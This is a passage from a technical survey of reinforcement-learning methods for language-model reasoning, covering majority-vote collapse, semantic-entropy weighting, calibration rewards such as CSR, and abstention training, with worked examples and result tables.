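Rahman and colleagues made majority-vote training work on Llama 3.2 3B by first giving the model extra pretraining on mathematical text and fine-tuning it on full reasoning. When they fine-tuned it without the extra pretraining, majority-vote training produced only modest gains. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model did not improve under any of the weak rewards they tried.

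They attribute the benefit of full reasoning to faithfulness, meaning how often a response's reasoning supports its final answer. A language-model judge rated reasoning as more faithful in the models trained on full solutions. Such a model may be less likely to repeat an answer it hasn't derived, though the experiment doesn't separate this effect from other benefits of the training.

This preparation adds outside information before the label-free stage begins, because Rahman and colleagues used known answers to select only reasoning with a correct final answer. The preparation also leaves the reward unchanged, and a better starting point doesn't guarantee lasting stability. A fine-tuned Llama model still collapsed in the runs by He and colleagues.

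### Forecasting collapse

To compare base models quickly, He and colleagues count the steps until each model collapses under majority-vote training, a measure they call the Model Collapse Step. The trial runs for all seven models generated about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training with gold labels. The step count predicted the gains from gold-label training better than pass@k, which also approaches 1 on multiple-choice questions if the model guesses enough times.

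The forecast can help a developer choose a model and decide how closely to watch it, but it doesn't change what training rewards. The count can't be used directly as a safe number of steps for a normal run, because the trial settings make collapse happen sooner.

### Catching a false consensus early

Lin and colleagues try to act while a correct minority answer can still recover. They call this period the extinction window. On MATH-500 it lasted for about the first third of training, and on the harder AIME problems it closed sooner. Their method, TTRL-Guard, tracks each problem's flip rate, here the fraction of recent steps at which its majority answer changed. It then intervenes in three ways:

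1. While the majority answer keeps changing, the problem counts for less in the update. The reduction is larger if the current majority share is also high.
2. During this period, any other answer with at least a quarter of the samples earns a small reward.
3. If a problem's answers once competed but one now dominates, the program skips some of its updates. It skips at most a quarter of all problems at each step.

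The table shows average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The method also reduced the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse, from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. But on the MATH-500 problems where it still got worse, its accuracy fell further on average, by 75 points compared with 63 under TTRL. This may be because the method mainly prevented the milder declines.

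TTRL-Guard uses no outside information, so it slows convergence on one answer whether or not that answer is correct. The small reward in the second rule can preserve a wrong runner-up as easily as a correct one, and it doesn't protect a correct answer with less than a quarter of the samples. If a wrong answer leads from the start, the flip rate stays low and can't be used to detect the error. A separate rule slightly reduces the weight of problems on which one answer has always dominated, but these include problems the model always gets right.

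Lin and colleagues found the method most useful when the model's initial accuracy was between about 30 and 70 percent. Below that range, there are often too few correct samples to save, and above it, the majority answer is usually already right. The best settings also varied between datasets, and choosing them by accuracy would require some questions with known answers.

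## Using agreement together with known correct answers

When the correct answers to training questions are known, the reward can come from those answers instead of from agreement. Researchers still use semantic entropy in such training. Some use it to decide how much each question should change the model, or when to train on that question. Others use it to check whether the model is still exploring, or train the model so that agreement among its answers becomes a better sign of correctness. These aims can conflict because some favour low semantic entropy and others favour high.

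### Scaling updates by uncertainty

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEED-GRPO*, argue that training should change the model less on questions where its answers scatter, because such questions probably lie beyond its current ability and large updates could be unstable. Their method multiplies every advantage for a question by the same factor:

A′ᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) × f(α × SE / ln G)

The reward rᵢ comes from the gold label, SE is the question's semantic entropy, and ln G is the largest entropy possible with G samples. The factor changes the size of an update but not which answers it makes more likely. The formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and so does the baseline, a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO.

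The table works through two questions with eight samples each, taking f(x) = 1 − x and α = 0.5.

| | Confident question | Uncertain question |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 7 correct, 1 wrong | 2 correct, 6 different wrong answers |
| Semantic entropy | 0.38 | 1.91 |
| Factor | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Advantage of a correct sample | +0.125 → +0.11 | +0.75 → +0.41 |
| Advantage of a wrong sample | −0.875 → −0.80 | −0.25 → −0.14 |

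A linear f with α = 0.02 worked best in the experiments. If f has the form used here, the factor never falls below 0.98, which seems too small a change to matter much. The paper's estimate of semantic entropy averages −ln p over the clusters without the usual weighting by size. For the confident question, this gives 1.11 instead of 0.38, because the one sample with a different answer counts as much as the other seven together.

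Chen, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,500 problems from MATH and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. The baseline, Dr. GRPO, averaged 51.4 percent. Three runs of SEED-GRPO averaged 54.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and the best run reached 56.6. But that run had 928 updates, compared with 400 for Dr. GRPO. After 384 updates, SEED-GRPO was ahead on MATH-500 (81.4 percent against 80.0) and behind by one problem on AIME 2024 (40.0 percent against 43.3). Longer training could therefore explain much of the gain.

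### Matching the weight to what a question can teach

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, object that the questions with high entropy can be the ones a model would learn the most from. Suppose a model gives eight different answers to each of two questions. All eight are wrong on one question, and one is right on the other. The semantic entropy is 2.08 for both. The question with only wrong answers produces no update, because all its rewards are equal. On the other question, training could reinforce the rare correct answer, but scaling by entropy weakens that update.

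They also point out that entropy treats a near miss and a wildly wrong answer as equally different from the right one. Their own method, GCPO, uses a different weight:

weight = (1 − α_G D²) × (1 + α_G R)

D measures how far apart the answers' embeddings are, either between pairs of answers or between each cluster and a common centre. R measures how much the rewards vary. It is 0 when they are all equal and 1 when half the samples are correct. The strength α_G is α / ln G. With eight samples and α = 0.6, which did well in the paper's tests, the reward factor is 1.29 when four samples are correct, 1.22 when two are and 1 when none are.

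The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on questions about stories (NarrativeQA), questions about research papers (Qasper) and questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA). The HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the reference answer.

| Training | NarrativeQA, accuracy | Qasper, accuracy | HotpotQA, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.2 | 11.6 | 50.0 |
| GRPO scaled by semantic entropy | 71.8 | 13.3 | 57.3 |
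| GCPO, distance between answers | 72.6 | 13.7 | 60.0 |
| GCPO, distance between clusters | 73.8 | 13.9 | 60.8 |

Scaling by semantic entropy alone achieved about 70 percent of GCPO's best gain on each task. So entropy was a useful weight here, despite the paper's title, though the alternatives were somewhat better.

The results in mathematics are less clear. GCPO reached 74.7 percent on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and GRPO with only the entropy factor reached 68.5. The full SEED-GRPO recipe had scored 75.4, which suggests that its other settings mattered more than the entropy factor. Zhang, Shi and colleagues also measured how well each signal tracks gradient variance, which is how much the updates computed from different samples differ. On MATH, the correlation was 0.41 for semantic entropy and up to 0.61 for GCPO's distances. On the harder OlympiadBench, it was at most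 0.17 for every signal. They suggest that valid solutions to hard problems can differ widely, and that a wrong solution can be almost identical to a right one except for a single slip.

### Ordering the questions

Semantic entropy can also measure how difficult a question is. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) sample eight responses to each question before training and sort the questions from low to high semantic entropy. The model trains on the lower half first. This order is meant to keep the variety of the model's output from collapsing early. High-entropy questions come later but keep their full weight.

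In tests on six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.9 percent accuracy before this training. Training with GRPO alone lowered the average to 35.4 percent, while GRPO with ordered questions raised it to 42.1 percent. More than a third of the 6.7-point gain from ordering the questions therefore only recovered accuracy that the model lost under GRPO alone.

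The complete method, SENT, also limits how much training can change the model's predictions for tokens it is already nearly certain of. With these limits in place, average accuracy was 43.3 percent without ordering, 43.8 with two stages and 42.3 with three. Ordering therefore seems to help mainly when nothing else preserves variety.

Semantic entropy is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because questions that the model consistently answers with the same wrong answer have low entropy and are classed as easy. When the correct answers are known, sorting questions by the share of correct samples would avoid this.

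### Tracking the variety of strategies

During reinforcement learning, the average entropy of the next-token predictions often falls, which looks like a loss of exploration. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that this average is misleading because most of a response is routine text, such as arithmetic. The average can fall because the arithmetic has become more predictable, even if the model's plans still vary.

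They therefore measure semantic entropy over strategies instead of final answers:

1. From a large set of successful solutions, a program collects phrases of three to five words, such as "let's try a different approach".
2. It clusters the phrases by meaning.
3. It keeps the 20 percent of clusters that occur in the most solutions, on the idea that general strategies recur across problems.
4. During training, it computes the entropy of how often the model uses each of these phrases.

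In Qwen models, this entropy rose steadily while accuracy improved and token entropy fell. In a Llama model, it began to rise only later. High entropy is a good sign here, whereas an agreement reward lowers the entropy of final answers. Both can happen at once because a model can reach the same answer by many different plans. The evidence is correlational, though, and responses also grew longer during training. Longer responses contain more of these phrases, which could raise the measured entropy even if the mix of strategies stayed the same.

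The training method HICRA raises the advantage of each token in a planning phrase by 20 percent of the advantage's absolute value. An advantage of +0.5 becomes +0.6, and one of −0.5 becomes −0.4, so success reinforces planning phrases more and failure discourages them less. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 89.0 percent on MATH-500 with HICRA, compared with 83.0 with GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had gains on four benchmarks and losses on two. Encouraging variety in every token lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 to 57.4 percent, compared with 77.6 under GRPO.

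### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

Training on correctness alone gives every wrong sample the same reward, whether or not it matches other wrong samples. A model can therefore learn to repeat the same error without extra penalty. Yu and colleagues' method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), rewards correct samples for agreeing with the other samples and wrong samples for disagreeing with them.

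CSR compares each sample with every other sample in its group. A comparison succeeds if the sample is correct and the two answers match, or if it is wrong and they differ. Yu and colleagues score the comparisons by cross-entropy, with the match value limited to the range from ε to 1 − ε so that the logarithm stays finite. A success scores ln(1 − ε) and a failure ln ε. Rescaling these scores to 1 and 0 and averaging them gives

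cⱼ = mⱼ if sample j is correct, and 1 − mⱼ if it is wrong

where mⱼ is the share of the other samples that match sample j. The full reward is

rⱼ = qⱼ + λcⱼ

where qⱼ is 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one. The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

Suppose a group of eight samples splits 5, 2 and 1, and the answer given twice is correct. Each correct sample matches one of the seven others, so c is 0.14. Each of the five wrong samples that share an answer differs from three of the seven others, so c is 0.43. The remaining wrong sample differs from all seven, so c is 1. With λ = 1, the total rewards are 1.14, 0.43 and 1.00. The table compares the resulting advantages, after GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, with those from other rewards.

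| Reward | Wrong answer given five times | Correct answer given twice | Wrong answer given once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Correctness only | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| CSR | −0.77 | +1.43 | +0.99 |

CSR discourages the false consensus more strongly than a reward for correctness alone, but it also makes the isolated wrong answer more likely. At the final weight of 1.2, the isolated wrong answer receives a reward of 1.20 and the correct one 1.17. At that weight, a correct answer must appear in at least three of the eight samples to receive a higher reward than an isolated error.

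If all eight samples are wrong but not identical, correctness alone gives no signal, while CSR still breaks up the largest cluster. If all eight give the same wrong answer, both rewards are zero for every sample, so the model learns nothing from its most consistent errors, even with a gold label.

The correctness term is essential. When Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on the agreement term alone, its accuracy fell from 19 percent to about 3 percent within 2,000 training examples, because wrong answers that differ from one another earn nearly the full reward under that term.

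### Accuracy, calibration and AUROC

The main tests used the same three models, 10,000 HotpotQA training questions and four test sets as the correctness-only training described earlier. Yu and colleagues also compared CSR with two methods that train a model to state its confidence. Rewarding Doubt rewards only the stated confidence, while RLCR also rewards correct answers. The table shows averages over the models and test sets.

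| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 0.211 | 0.759 |
| Correctness only | 41.0% | 0.216 | 0.766 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 33.7% | 0.151 | 0.780 |
| RLCR | 39.0% | 0.182 | 0.693 |
| CSR | 40.1% | 0.116 | 0.836 |

Compared with correctness-only training, CSR nearly halved calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. The largest drop was for Llama on HotpotQA, from 30.8 percent with correctness alone to 27.0 percent with CSR. Accuracy may have fallen partly because CSR rewards isolated errors. Rewarding Doubt's accuracy is low partly because refusals count as wrong, and its Mistral model refused to answer 34.5 percent of the HotpotQA questions.

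For the untrained, correctness-only and CSR models, a question counts as right when computing AUROC if at least half of its 16 samples are right. If no answer reaches half of the samples, the question counts as wrong and its entropy is also high, so the scoring rule itself links entropy to correctness. The methods with stated confidence gave a single greedy answer, so their AUROCs are not strictly comparable with the others. The comparison between CSR and correctness-only training is fairer because both use the same rule.

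The improvement doesn't depend on one uncertainty score. Yu and colleagues measured uncertainty with four other sampling-based scores that they hadn't used in training, and CSR had better average calibration and AUROC than the untrained and correctness-only models in 23 of 24 comparisons. CSR also helped when the models declined to answer the questions they were least certain about. For Qwen, the rejection accuracy averaged over all cut-offs was 0.555 with CSR and 0.507 with correctness-only training.

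### Fine-tuning for varied answers

Li and colleagues also tried to make errors show up as disagreement, but they never rewarded wrong answers for differing. They fine-tuned on several wordings of each correct answer and tried direct preference optimisation on pairs of lists. In each pair, the preferred list expresses the correct answer in varied wordings, and the rejected list repeats it in nearly the same words.

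The entropy threshold was set so that 80 percent of correct answers passed as reliable. After fine-tuning on varied wordings, the share of wrong answers that also passed fell from 33.7 to 19.0 percent on a set of real Google searches and from 30.3 to 22.4 percent on SQuAD.

Fine-tuning on varied wordings lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69.3 to 60.8 percent, though ordinary fine-tuning lowered it further, to 55.5 percent. Preference training left accuracy at 69.5 percent and raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.778 to 0.816. Variety also creates false alarms on questions with several valid answers.

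### Training a model to abstain

A program can decline a question when its semantic entropy is high, but this requires several samples for each question. Training can instead teach a model to express doubt in a single response. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) have the model write "sure" or "unsure" after its answer, with "unsure" counting as abstaining. They sample ten responses per question. A response earns one reward if it says "sure" and at least five of the ten give its answer, or if it says "unsure" and fewer than five do.

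The confidence reward alone would teach a model to express confidence in any wrong answer it repeats, so An and Xu add a reward for matching the gold label. But the label doesn't affect whether "sure" or "unsure" earns the confidence reward. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Canada, and six samples answer "Toronto" and four "Ottawa". A response of "Toronto, sure" earns the confidence reward, while "Toronto, unsure" earns neither reward, even though doubt would be appropriate. "Ottawa, unsure" earns both. The method therefore trains stated confidence to follow agreement, and relies on the gold-label reward to make the agreed answer correct.

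An and Xu trained models on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions. The table shows the share of all questions that Llama 3 8B Instruct answered correctly without abstaining. The two comparison methods label each whole question as known or unknown according to its semantic entropy, then train the model with fine-tuning or GRPO.

| Training | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Google searches | SciQ |
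|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| Entropy labels, fine-tuning | 45.9 | 24.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Entropy labels, GRPO | 35.1 | 47.3 | 13.0 | 46.4 |
| An and Xu's method | 59.4 | 61.7 | 21.7 | 52.4 |

Outside the training set, fine-tuning on entropy labels made the model withhold or lose most of its correct answers. An and Xu's method kept many more of them. It also had the highest combined score for keeping correct answers and declining questions the model had got wrong on the three unfamiliar datasets. On ParaRel itself, fine-tuning on entropy labels had the higher combined score, at 76.6 against 74.3.

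Some questions cannot be answered as posed, whatever a model has learned. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to decline such questions and then ask for clarification or name the missing information.

### Unlabelled questions and computing costs

Gold labels correct a model only on the questions that have them, and the effect on other questions varies. With CSR, Llama's AUROC rose by 0.21 on HotpotQA, which it was trained on, but by only 0.03 to 0.06 on the other three sets. Qwen's gains were about as large on the other sets as on HotpotQA. All four sets consist of short factual questions, so these results are weak evidence about long answers or subjects where labels are scarce. None of the sets focuses on popular misconceptions, where a model is most likely to repeat an error.

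Sampling adds little computation during GRPO, which already draws a group of responses for each question, but ordering the questions before training requires separate samples. Drawing eight responses for each of the 17,000 problems used with SENT means generating 136,000 responses before the first update. Training with CSR can reduce the number of samples needed later. On HotpotQA, Llama's AUROC was about 0.90 with eight samples after CSR, compared with 0.74 with 32 samples before it.

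Judging free-text answers also adds computation. With 16 samples per question, CSR's evaluation needs 120 judgments of whether two answers match and 16 of whether an answer is correct. A training group of eight answers needs 28 and 8, so 10,000 questions require 360,000 judgments in total. Yu and colleagues tried using a simple measure of word overlap, instead of a judge, to decide whether answers match. The average calibration error changed by less than 0.01, but the average AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06. AUROC fell most on web-search questions with full-sentence answers, by 0.15 for Qwen, probably because word overlap misses many paraphrases.
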